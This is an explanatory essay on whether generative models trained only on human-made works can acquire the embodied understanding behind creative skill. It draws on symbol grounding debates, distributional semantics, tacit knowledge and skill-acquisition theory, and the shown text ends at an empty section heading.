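# Can models trained on human-made data acquire the embodied understanding behind human creative skill?

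## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, pictures, music or video after training on very large collections of such works, mostly made by people. Those people learned their crafts through bodily experience, as they handled paint and instruments, got tired and hungry, and burned their fingers. A model learns only from the works they made. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a learner can acquire the creative ability behind the works from the works alone, or only their surface statistical patterns.

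A writer who has never touched dough can describe a woman kneading it by drawing on cookbooks, bakers' memoirs and novels. The description might say that the dough clings to her fingers, then lets go, tightens and springs back when pushed, and a baker might find it accurate. The writer may have learned something about dough itself, or only how people write about it. A language model that produces the same scene is a more extreme case, because the writer has at least felt similar materials, such as chewing gum and mud.

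### Learning by predicting the next word

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and recalculates the probabilities. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77.

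Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that at first predicts badly. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each miss. The model does the same over billions or trillions of words. After its guesses, an algorithm shifts the parameters so that the true next word would have had a higher probability. The penalty for a guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word. If the true word were "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the penalty would be −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it were "that", with a probability of 0.08, the penalty would be −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is always the next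 word in the text.

Anything that improves a model's guesses about the next word lowers its penalty in training, and many things can improve them. To continue "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", it helps to have learned that these are all flowers. To continue "The square root of 4 is", arithmetic helps. Similarly, a model that has absorbed something about how kneading changes dough will be better at predicting the word after "she kept pushing until the dough turned smooth and" than a model that has not. Much of the dispute is about whether "absorbed something about dough" is a fair description of what happened.

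Developers then train the model further, in stages together called post-training. They use instructions paired with good responses, pairs of answers labeled with the one a person or another model preferred, and problems with checkable solutions. A chatbot's prose therefore reflects raters' preferences as well as the human writing it was first trained on.

How unusual the output is depends partly on a setting called the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin note that if the program always takes the most probable word, the text is generic and repetitive. If it draws freely from the whole list, it picks enough rare words to make the sentences strange. The temperature adjusts the balance. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, which is enough by itself to make the output more improbable.

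### How word counts can carry a texture

The idea that words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts makes learning from text plausible. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, traces it to philosophers and linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives an example. A reader who does not know the word "ongchoi" finds it sautéed with garlic, served over rice, and with leaves in a salty sauce. Because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts, the reader correctly concludes that ongchoi is a leafy green.

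The same method works for how things feel. The counts below are invented. They show how many times each word on the left appears within a few words of "press", "stretch", "snap" and "oven" in a collection of text.

| | press | stretch | snap | oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dough | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| putty | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| cracker | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of four dimensions. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To compute it, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

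cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For dough that is √(36 + 36 + 0 + 9) = 9, and the other two rows also come to 9. So:

- dough and putty: (6×8 + 6×4 + 0×1 + 3×0) / (9×9) = 72/81 ≈ 0.89
- dough and cracker: (6×1 + 6×0 + 0×8 + 3×4) / (9×9) = 18/81 ≈ 0.22

Because counts are never negative, the cosine runs from 0 to 1. Dough is close to putty and far from cracker, even though dough and crackers both belong in a kitchen. No sentence in the collection needs to state that dough and putty feel alike. The people who wrote the sentences had handled these things, or had read others who had, and that experience shaped their choice of verbs and therefore the counts. Suppose the collection also mentions that putty keeps the print of a thumb, but never mentions this of dough. A learner that treats neighbouring words alike will give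 a fair probability to dough keeping a thumbprint too. This is true of some doughs and false of others, which is why bakers poke a loaf to see if it is ready.

These similarities depend heavily on the choice of columns, though. Adding a fifth column for "flour", with 12 for dough, 12 for cracker and 0 for putty, lowers the similarity between dough and putty to 72/135, about 0.53, and raises that between dough and cracker to 162/225, or 0.72. Shared topic now counts for more than shared texture. Real systems show a similar effect. In a study that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the researchers looked two words to either side, and characters such as Dumbledore when they looked five.

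Boleda treats language models as a generalisation of this approach. They learn their vectors through prediction and adjust the vector for a word to its surroundings, rather than relying on one such table. "Mouse" therefore gets different vectors in "the mouse that ran" and "the mouse that broke". Such a system could represent texture separately from topic, but experiments are needed to show whether a given model does.

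### Grounding and embodiment

Grounding is a connection between a word, or an internal state of a system, and the thing in the world that it is about. Nothing in the table is grounded, since the row for dough leads only to more words. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could get such a connection, and Boleda divides the complaint into two parts. The first is that the knowledge comes from text alone, which multimodal models partly address by training on text together with images, sound or video. The second concerns reference. Someone who remarks at a particular moment that the cat is sleeping is talking about one cat (Lola, in Boleda's example), and general patterns of word use do not identify that cat. They also do not identify a particular lump of dough that is going slack on a board because the kitchen is warm.

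Embodiment is having a body through which one senses and acts. Sensorimotor experience is the experience of sensing and moving as each affects the other. For example, a baker pushes the dough, feels how much it resists, and adjusts the next push. Some authors also stress internal embodiment, the monitoring of the body's own states, such as hunger or fatigue.

The claim that thought depends on the body has weaker and stronger versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) applies the word "embodied" to thinking that relies heavily on the thinker's body beyond the brain, whether the body's role is causal or constitutive. The difference between those roles matters a lot for a model trained on records. If working by hand merely caused the baker to know certain things, someone else might acquire the same knowledge another way, including from print. If the handling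 is part of what the knowledge consists in, no one can acquire it from print.

Barsalou (2026), in *Grounded Cognition*, holds that cognition emerges as attention, memory, language and thought interact with the senses, movement and the surroundings. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, list four theses about cognition: that it is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. The embodied thesis bears most directly on a learner without a body.

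### What counts as a creative skill

The philosopher Margaret Boden holds that a creative product must be "new, surprising, and valuable". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains, Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at one:

- Combinational creativity joins old ideas in a new way. Someone adds wings to a horse and gets Pegasus; Niels Bohr compares the atom to the solar system.
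- Exploratory creativity finds something that the rules of a style already allowed. Dickens piles adjective upon adjective on Scrooge, which English grammar had always permitted.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules. Schoenberg dropped the requirement of a home key, and Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, and each got results that had been impossible before.

To be creative, a product need only be new to its maker. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz also invented it, because Newton did not copy him. This condition is hard to check for a model trained on much of the web.

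Boden thinks that programs can capture the rules of such styles and that computers can be creative. Psychologists' definitions don't rule this out either. Benedek (2026), in *Creativity*, gives the usual definition in cognitive science as the production of something both novel and effective. The philosopher Berys Gaut thinks that novelty and value may not be enough. A snowflake or a sunset can be unique and lovely, but nobody calls it creative, because no agent made it. On Gaut's account, creativity is a disposition that combines ability with motivation and works through "the exercise of choice, evaluation, understanding, and judgment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a handful of philosophers explicitly endorse the agency condition. But if Gaut is right, inspecting a paragraph about dough cannot establish that it is creative, because that also depends on how it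 was made.

For the purpose of comparing people with machines, a creative skill is a reliable ability to make new and valuable things, which includes judging and revising them. This definition leaves open whether the skill requires agency. Much of a person's creative skill is tacit, meaning that they show it by doing and cannot fully put it into words. The dough example involves two skills that are easy to confuse, working with dough and writing about it, and the writer's skill is the writing. For a potter or a pianist, movement is part of the skill, so the case for needing a body starts stronger than it does for prose.

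### Products, competence and understanding

The question of whether a model can acquire what lies behind human creative work includes at least three questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

The question can be about the product, competence or understanding. The first is whether the finished paragraph matches what a good human writer would produce, which readers who do not know its origin can judge. Competence is the general ability to make such works in new conditions. A test could set the kneading on a boat in a swell, give the baker arthritis, or switch to rye, which never turns springy the way wheat does. An editor could then object that dough this wet would not hold a ball, to see whether the revision fixes the right sentence. Understanding is a grasp of what the paragraph is about.

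Product, competence and understanding can occur separately. A plagiarist who copies out a fine passage on kneading has the product but no competence. A baker of forty years can understand dough as well as anyone and still be unable to write the passage. A well-read writer who has never touched dough is harder to judge. That writer has the product and quite possibly the competence, but whether they have understanding depends on what the word covers. If understanding means drawing the right inferences, such as that a loaf with too much water will spread, the writer may have plenty. If it includes knowing what stickiness feels like, the writer has a little from touching gum and mud, and a model trained only on text apparently has none.

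Sceptics can accept the quality of what models produce and still deny that models are creative. The 2026 preprint *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* lists the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős among the achievements of language models, and grants them remarkable productivity, meaning the power to build new structures out of given elements. It does not call them creative because, it argues, a model's output stays tied to identifiable stimuli, whereas people use language appropriately without any stimulus fixing what they say. Since this objection is about the process, better output would not answer it.

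### The two positions

On one view, human-made records are, or could be, enough. People with bodies made them, so they contain many traces of having a body, such as which verbs go with which nouns and where a singer breathes. A model that predicts these patterns well enough will have learned much of what produced them, and a body is one of several ways to collect that information. People who hold this view expect competence to grow with more and better data. Some of them doubt that "understanding" refers to anything testable beyond competence.

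On the opposing view, the records are what a skill leaves behind. The skill came from sensing, moving and wanting things, and the records contain none of these. A model trained on the records may match them closely and still make mistakes where they are sparse, or it may rarely make mistakes and still not understand what stickiness is. Some who hold this view think cameras and a robot arm would supply what is missing. Others think only a living thing, with something to lose, could have it.

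## Whether words learned from text can refer to the world

The most precise version of the view that records are not enough concerns reference. If nothing connects a model's word "dough" to dough, then its paragraph about kneading is, strictly speaking, about nothing, however well it reads. Philosophers debated such cases long before chatbots existed.

### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. Someone who already speaks a language might still make progress, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they know from their own lives what people tend to write about. Harnad then imagined a learner who has no first language and has never encountered anything the words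 describe. He thought this learner's task was impossible, and closer to the situation of the AI programs of the day, which manipulated symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People could read the output as being about horses, but the meaning would come from the readers, as it does with a printed book.

On Harnad's account, a system needs more than a camera to use "horse" as people do. It must be able to judge how alike two horses are, and to call them both horses without applying the name to mules and donkeys. For the first ability, Harnad proposed "iconic representations", internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses. These copies are too numerous and blend into each other too much to separate horses from mules. The system therefore also needs a "categorical representation", a filter that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever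 it might confuse with them, and the name is attached to the filter's output.

Harnad later put more weight on action. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he describes how learners acquire such filters through trial, error and correction, until they can do the right thing with the right kind of thing. An apprentice who bakes too early, gets a dense loaf and waits longer next time is learning the category "ready" in this way.

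Only some words need this treatment. Someone who can pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from hearing that it is a striped horse. Harnad and colleagues, in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), used graph theory to ask how few directly grounded words would do. An invented dictionary shows the idea, if one ignores every word in the definitions except the five that it defines:

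- water: what makes things wet
- wet: covered in water
- flour: the powder in dough
- dough: wet flour
- loaf: baked dough

No definition uses "loaf", so it can be removed. The other four words each help define another word, and they form what the paper calls the grounding kernel. Within the kernel, "water" and "wet" are defined using each other, as are "flour" and "dough". A learner who knows one word from each pair through direct experience, such as "water" and "flour", can learn the rest by reading their definitions, first "wet" from "water", then "dough" from "wet" and "flour", and then "loaf" from "dough". "Water" and "flour" are therefore a minimum grounding set. Harnad estimates that such a set for a real dictionary could have as few as 1,000 content words, among those that children learn earliest.

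This allows for a lot of learning from text, since a person who knew the right thousand words could in principle learn all the others from books. But on Harnad's view, a model trained only on text, including those books, does not know the meaning of even one of the thousand.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it notices which signals follow which. Once it is good enough at predicting one speaker's answers, it cuts the cable and replies in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the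 octopus can reply with praise, because earlier messages of that sort got praise. Then the speaker writes that a bear is coming and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to send.

The argument rests on one premise, which Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner state in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), that meaning cannot be learned from linguistic form alone. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so a system trained on it has no access to the intentions.

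Much of the story's persuasiveness, though, comes from how little the octopus has overheard. Two people's telegrams may never have mentioned bears. A language model is trained on text by hunters, zoologists and survivors of attacks, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The story therefore underestimated what a learner from text could say. This doesn't refute its premise, because Bender and Koller can reply that the chatbot still doesn't know what a bear is.

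*Understanding AI* (2024) disputes the premise, arguing that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world" and that language models therefore already understand language in an elementary sense. The likeness between dough and putty in the invented word counts is a small example of this mirroring. But a pattern in text can mirror the world without determining what the words refer to. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right", in their spatial senses, throughout the training text. The counts would be the same with the labels exchanged, and a model trained on the result would write just as fluently. The pattern therefore doesn't tie either word to a particular side, so if the model's word "left" refers to left, something besides the pattern must make it so.

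### Reference by way of other people

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière think that history can connect words to the world. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: connecting a word to other words, to sensory images, to entries in a database, to a shared understanding between two speakers, or to the thing it stands for. They argue that only the last, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem of symbols being defined only by other symbols. Linking "dough" to a stored impression of how dough feels links one inner state to another, and doesn't explain how the impression came to be about dough.

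Harnad partly conceded this in 1990, when he wrote that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does. He thought icons were connected to things simply by cause and effect, together with a history of dealing with those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a causal link and a history, but unlike Harnad, they allow the link to pass through other people.

Their first condition is that an internal state must carry information about the thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in view activate them. A text-trained model has had no direct contact with dough, but the people who wrote the text had, and what they wrote depended on what they had handled. If wet dough did not spread, fewer bakers would have complained about it. A state inside the model that responds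 to text about wet dough is therefore part of a causal chain that starts with dough.

Information of this kind is everywhere, and it cannot be wrong. When a stage machine produces smoke without fire, for example, the smoke does not misrepresent anything. Representations can be mistaken, so Coelho Mollo and Millière add a second condition from the philosophy of biology. A heart both thumps and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because hearts still exist as a result of past hearts pumping blood. Similarly, a neuron has the function of tracking edges if evolution or learning kept it because it tracked edges. When it fires at the sides of Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see edges that aren't there, it misrepresents because it fails to perform that function.

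The second condition is the hard one for a language model to meet, because next-word prediction scores it only on how well its predictions match text. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two ways around this problem.

The first goes through post-training. Suppose raters compare two explanations of why a loaf spread across the tray, and choose "the dough had too much water" because it is true. The training algorithm then makes similar answers more probable. Internal states that help the model get such facts right survive the adjustment because of how flour and water behave, so the standard of success now lies outside the text. The model may still get things wrong, but a state can fail at its function and still have that function, as a failing heart does.

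The second route, which Coelho Mollo and Millière propose more tentatively, needs only prediction. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, so a network with limited capacity predicts better by working out the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello, without the rules or a view of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that it still kept an internal record of the board, with each square marked as empty, belonging to the player about to move, or belonging to the opponent. When they flipped a piece in this record, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the record to make its predictions. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, unlike kneading, and Coelho Mollo and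 Millière expect this route to work only in limited domains.

Florin Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that raters can reward only what they believe. Many cooks wrongly think that searing a steak seals in the juices. If the raters think so too, training will favour states that track opinions about steak rather than facts about it. This problem is smaller where outputs can be tested without relying on opinion, as when a computer program runs or crashes, and larger for descriptive prose. A rater who picks the livelier of two kneading scenes has probably not checked either against real dough. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the raters' preferences emphasised factual accuracy, which mostly excludes literary description. Their stronger argument therefore applies better to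 a chatbot's baking advice than to its fiction about bakers.

Harnad, who had skimmed the paper, raised a more basic objection in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near it, yet they can refer to it because they got the word from others, who got it from others in turn. On this view, a language model can refer to uranium in the same way. Harnad agrees that people learn most words from others, but writes that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". He argues that people learn these words by relying on others they have grounded for themselves, such as "heavy" and "metal", as do blind people who learn about colour from the sighted.

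The uranium example does fall short here. It shows only that a speaker who has learned some words first-hand can learn others second-hand, not that all of them could be second-hand. But Harnad requires some first-hand words because a learner without any would circle forever among meaningless symbols, which is a problem for someone trying to find out what the words mean. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model does not have to find anything out. The causal chain and the training history fix what its states are about, whether or not the model could ever tell. Harnad is asking what would make words mean something to their user, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes words about one thing rather than another, and explicitly leave open whether models understand anything.

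### Borrowing the connection

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that the models' link to the world runs through people, and conclude from this that models do not solve the grounding problem. They circumvent it, by using content that people have already grounded. The paper puts the claim in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things through the arrows between them. (It has no connection with Harnad's categories.)

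A person in some situation h, with a question and some background knowledge, has two routes to conclusions about the world. One is to consult reliable writing and interpret it, which yields a set of statements, P_human(h). The other is to type a prompt, get a string of words from a trained model and interpret that, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

that is, when everything the person takes from the answer was already available from reliable sources. Suppose that those sources support two statements about a sticky dough, that it may have too much water and that a warm kitchen makes it worse. If the model offers the first and adds that a spoonful of sugar will dry the dough out, the second claim falls outside the set. Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination as a failure of this kind, and they consider such failures intrinsic to the architecture.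 By this definition a hallucination can happen to be true, if the sources do not warrant it. That makes the framework a reasonable test of a reference tool and an odd one for creative work, which people value partly for going beyond what is already written.

The framework is more helpful on ambiguity. Two bakers type the same words: "My dough is still sticky, should I knead it longer?" One has wheat flour, for which the answer may well be yes. The other has rye, which stays sticky however long anyone kneads it. The model sees one prompt, so the only safe conclusions are those that hold in both kitchens:

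safe answers to a prompt = the intersection of P_human(h) over every situation h that could lead to it

A friend in the kitchen would look in the bowl to see which flour it is, but the model has to rely on the baker's answer.

Floridi and colleagues' diagram of the two routes has an extra arrow, labelled "experience", that runs from the person straight to the world. The model has no such arrow, which is the basis for their main thesis that models lack unmediated access to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière would accept that thesis but deny that reference requires unmediated access. The mathematics cannot settle this disagreement, because Floridi and colleagues treat the step from words to meaning as something the user does when setting up the framework. The diagram therefore has no place for a model's own meanings, if it had any.

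Harnad agreed with them that models borrow from people, but denied that models circumvent grounding. In his view, models cheat by using "a superhuman database of crib notes" written by people who had done the grounding themselves. He also thinks the experience arrow captures too little, because grounding requires the ability to act on things as well as to receive impressions of them. He would look for grounding in a robot that could pass for a person in both what it does and what it says.

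According to the same reply, though, when someone learns a new word from a description, the words in the description have to be grounded only for the learner, not for the source. A baker can therefore learn what a "windowpane test" is from a chatbot that has never touched dough. The test is to stretch a piece of dough and see whether it goes thin enough to let light through without tearing. The baker's experience of handling dough supplies the grounding. Readers likewise bring their own grounding to a story, so a passage can work on them fully even if Harnad is right about the model that wrote it.

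*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. People's dealings with things shape their language, the language shapes the training data, and the data shape the numbers inside the model. If the model's words refer at all, they do so derivatively, and their grounding still comes from "human world-directed practice, sedimented in language". This is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about causal chains, and Harnad could accept most of it, provided the result was not called understanding.

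### Thinking without senses

Harnad's demand for sensorimotor contact assumes that words cannot mean anything to a mind that has never sensed or handled anything. The philosopher David Chalmers questions this in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), arguing that there could in principle be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but cannot sense. In the eleventh century Ibn Sina described a similar case, a man created in mid-air, with his sight veiled and his limbs touching nothing, who would still know that he existed. A pure thinker might also reason well about logic and numbers, but it is hard to see how it could think that dough is sticky in the way a baker does. Chalmers accepts that there would be serious limits on what it could think about. He concludes only that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they don't think or understand.

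Contact with something outside language need not be bodily, either. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define grounding as a consistent, causal tie between symbols and things that exist independently of them, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They take intelligence to consist of four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models already predict text well, but that the other three abilities do, because a system cannot judge which outcomes are better or find out what its actions cause without feedback from something that follows its own rules. The source of that feedback can be digital. In their example, a language model runs on a server, with files for memory and a cooperative human to get it past bot checks.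 Its goal is to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline, so it might sell code fixes, see which kind of work pays best, and do more of that.

The example separates grounding from having a body, since even a programmer without a body could learn from a crash that the code is wrong. Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone could provide grounding, because their argument does not depend on the answer.

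They also consider the objection that physical intuition, the everyday sense of how things fall, bend and resist, needs a body. They answer that intelligence does not require physical intuition, and that a system could in theory learn such intuition from pictures and sound. But they grant that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way to model physical intuition". This barely weakens their argument, because an agent that sells code has no use for physical intuition, though a writer describing a woman at a kneading trough needs a good deal of it.

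### What an answer would settle about creative skill

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a thought experiment in which an untrained network is given random parameters that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. On their account, the copy's states refer to nothing because it has no training history. Yet it would write the same paragraph about dough as the original, and it would make the same revision if an editor objected that the dough was too wet to hold the shape of a ball. The thought experiment therefore has an implication beyond the one they intended. If only one network's states refer to anything but both networks write the same text, then reference in this sense is not what makes the writing good.

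The philosopher Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is too marginal a part of training to determine whether a model's output means anything, since it is not what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that the quality of a system's output and whether it has meaning are "orthogonal issues", because many simple creatures have inner states that are about things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard for reference is also easy to meet. They say that the neurons that represent edges do not understand edges. In a comment on their blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the states of an ordinary industrial controller so that they guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for reference, a heating system refers to the temperature of the kitchen, even though it cannot describe the heat. The post also raises the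 possibility that the content of a model's states is partly alien, because training rewards whatever helps prediction, even if it does not divide the world as people do. A state that responds to "dough" might track something like dough as it figures in recipes, which would explain why a model can give good advice about proving times but has a poor sense of what an hour of kneading does to the shoulders.

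Settling the question in Harnad's favour would also tell us little about competence. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) grants that ChatGPT does far better than anyone had expected, and looks for the explanation in constraints inherent in language that emerge only at very large scale. He can therefore accept any level of skill in the output and still deny that the model understands. Adding a robot body might not satisfy him either, because he says in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding* that he thinks meaning and understanding also require sentience.

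Referring to particular things matters to the craft of some kinds of writing. A eulogy, for example, has to be about a particular person, and a model writing one has only what the family typed in. A friend of the person who died could remember something that nobody thought to mention. Fiction is mostly free of this requirement. A novelist describing dough only has to make it behave like real dough, because the description doesn't refer to any particular dough.

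Being able to refer to something correctly is not much help by itself in creative writing. A novelist who has read one news story about enriched uranium can refer to the metal correctly, and can also have a thief slip a ten-centimetre cube of it into a coat pocket and run for a bus. The cube would weigh about 19 kilograms, more than twice as much as an iron cube of the same size. The novelist knows which metal the word refers to but hasn't connected the word with weight, or weight with what a coat, an arm and a running man can bear. Someone who had lifted the cube would not make this mistake, and a model that had read the density of uranium and many descriptions of people carrying heavy things might not make it either.

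## Whether a creative skill can be learned from its recorded products

Someone who has carried heavy things knows roughly what 19 kilograms would do to a coat pocket, but would find that knowledge hard to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and for a given tilt, halving the speed makes the necessary curve four times as tight. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off, because there is no time to apply it.

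Polanyi's point concerns what people can say about their skill, but a statistical learner can also draw on records of what they did. Someone who filmed a thousand cyclists and measured the curves could work out the rule about speed, although none of the cyclists could state it. However, the film would not show how hard their palms pressed on the handlebars. Whether a learner can get a creative skill from its products therefore depends on how much of the skill shows in them and whether the learner can use it.

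### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave a well-known account of how people acquire skills that they cannot explain. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) describes the novice as following rules about features that anyone can recognise, "just like a computer following a program". For example, a learner driver changes into second gear when the speedometer shows 10. An advanced beginner has driven enough to use cues that nobody can define exactly, such as the sound of a straining engine.

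Learners soon face more cues than they can attend to. A competent driver copes by choosing a plan, which determines what to ignore. On a curved motorway exit, this driver thinks about speed, not gears, decides that the car is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake. No rule determines which plan to choose, so the driver feels responsible for the result and is relieved or shaken by it. Dreyfus thinks that people get past competence only if they accept this emotional involvement, and cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who stayed detached stopped improving. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert lifts off the accelerator without having to decide.

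On this account, an expert has learned to distinguish a huge number of situations and respond to each. Dreyfus mentions an estimate of 100,000 types of position for an expert chess player. The Dreyfus brothers once had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests that strong moves don't need conscious analysis, though it comes from only one player. It doesn't show what Kaplan's brain was doing instead, or that good moves require emotional involvement. Chess programs that feel nothing now beat every grandmaster.

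Rousse and Dreyfus, in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, defend a later version of the model as true of both everyday and elite skills. The sociologist Harry Collins (2016) disagrees in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, because people can learn to balance on a bicycle or say a tongue-twister without passing through the standard stages. Children don't start learning their first language by memorising grammar rules either, and a writer's skill is built on that language.

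### A pianist who watched another pianist's shoulders

In *Ways of the Hand*, the sociologist David Sudnow describes in great detail how he went from following rules to improvising jazz fluently on the piano. The philosopher William Day (2001) quotes the book at length in *Jazz Improvisation, the Body, and the Ordinary*. After a year of lessons and an embarrassing appearance at a jazz club, Sudnow felt that he understood chords, the keyboard and the principles of melody. For the next few years he practised several hours a day, mostly at home and alone. He knew the materials of jazz, but he compares this sort of playing to a stutterer's or a new foreigner's attempts at a smooth sentence.

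The turning point for Sudnow came when he watched the pianist Jimmy Rowles, night after night. Rowles's shoulders and torso swayed as he moved from chord to chord, which seemed to be how he kept the beat steady at very slow tempos. When Sudnow copied the movement, his own playing gained much of the "breathing quality" of Rowles's. He came to describe jazz as "singings with my fingers", and concluded that defining it means describing the body's ways.

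Sudnow had been listening to records all along without learning that beat from them. But Day points out that he was an unusual student. Jazz musicians traditionally learn by transcribing recorded solos, which Sudnow called a "horrendous task" and seldom tried, and by playing with other people, which he mostly avoided. A novice might replay the same solo until the record wore out, learning which sounds mattered and why they were worth playing. Day thinks Sudnow neglected listening because he was so absorbed in what his hands were doing.

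His case is therefore weak evidence of how much recordings contain. But a musician who copies a solo learns from their own attempts as well as from the recording. They play a phrase, hear that it drags where the original doesn't, and try again. A program that generates audio can skip part of this because it has no fingers to train. It has to reproduce the sound of Rowles's beat but not the swaying that produced it, unless the swaying also shaped what Rowles chose to play next.

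### Hubert Dreyfus against two kinds of AI

Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the foreword to the rewritten edition of Sudnow's book, used his and his brother's account of skill to criticize the AI of the 1970s and 1980s. Programmers then tried to give machines knowledge as facts and rules. If experts do not follow rules, a programmer who asks for their rules will get the ones they learned as beginners, and the program will never do better than a competent person. This objection does not apply to a neural network, which adjusts to examples until it responds differently to different situations. The brothers thought something close to this happened in an expert's brain.

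In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that networks avoid the old problem, but he raised another. A set of examples can be generalised to new cases in many ways, and a network will generalise as people do only if it treats the same things as alike. Dreyfus thought that people's sense of what is alike depends on their needs, desires and emotions, and on having a body that moves and gets hurt as human bodies do. As an example, he told a story, probably a legend, about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned to recognise the light on the day the tanks were photographed.

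This is a serious worry for a model trained on a few hundred photographs. But a language model learns from billions of sentences in which people have treated some things as alike and others as different, so it can learn much of their sense of similarity without sharing the needs behind it. Whether it learns enough is an empirical question.

### What goes into a prompt

In *Disembodied creativity in generative AI*, Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig (2025) apply the five stages to people who make pictures by typing instructions to a model. A prompt can contain only what its author can put into words, and most expert knowledge is tacit. They conclude that someone who creates only by prompting will stay near novice level.

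One of their examples comes from a documentary about the architect Frank Gehry. Gehry is unhappy with a model of a building and says that it seems a little pompous, and that he doesn't know how to put part of the problem into words. In another scene he is stuck again, then suddenly says to corrugate the cardboard, and likes the result. The example illustrates tacit knowledge well, but it partly undermines their conclusion, because Gehry's model maker altered the cardboard. Gehry used his tacit knowledge to judge the model by eye, gave a short instruction in words and then judged the result, as a person can with an image generator. Somebody who had only ever written prompts might not develop that judgment, so the argument is more convincing about how people learn than about what experts can do with the tool.

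The argument also concerns the person writing the prompt, and leaves open what the model has learned. If someone asks for a kitchen at dawn without saying where the shadows go, the model places them based on pictures by people who knew. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig compare a novelist who orders a whole chapter by prompt to a busy politician who hires a ghostwriter. The politician is certainly not writing a book, but the ghostwriter, who corresponds to the model, is.

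### What no learner can get back

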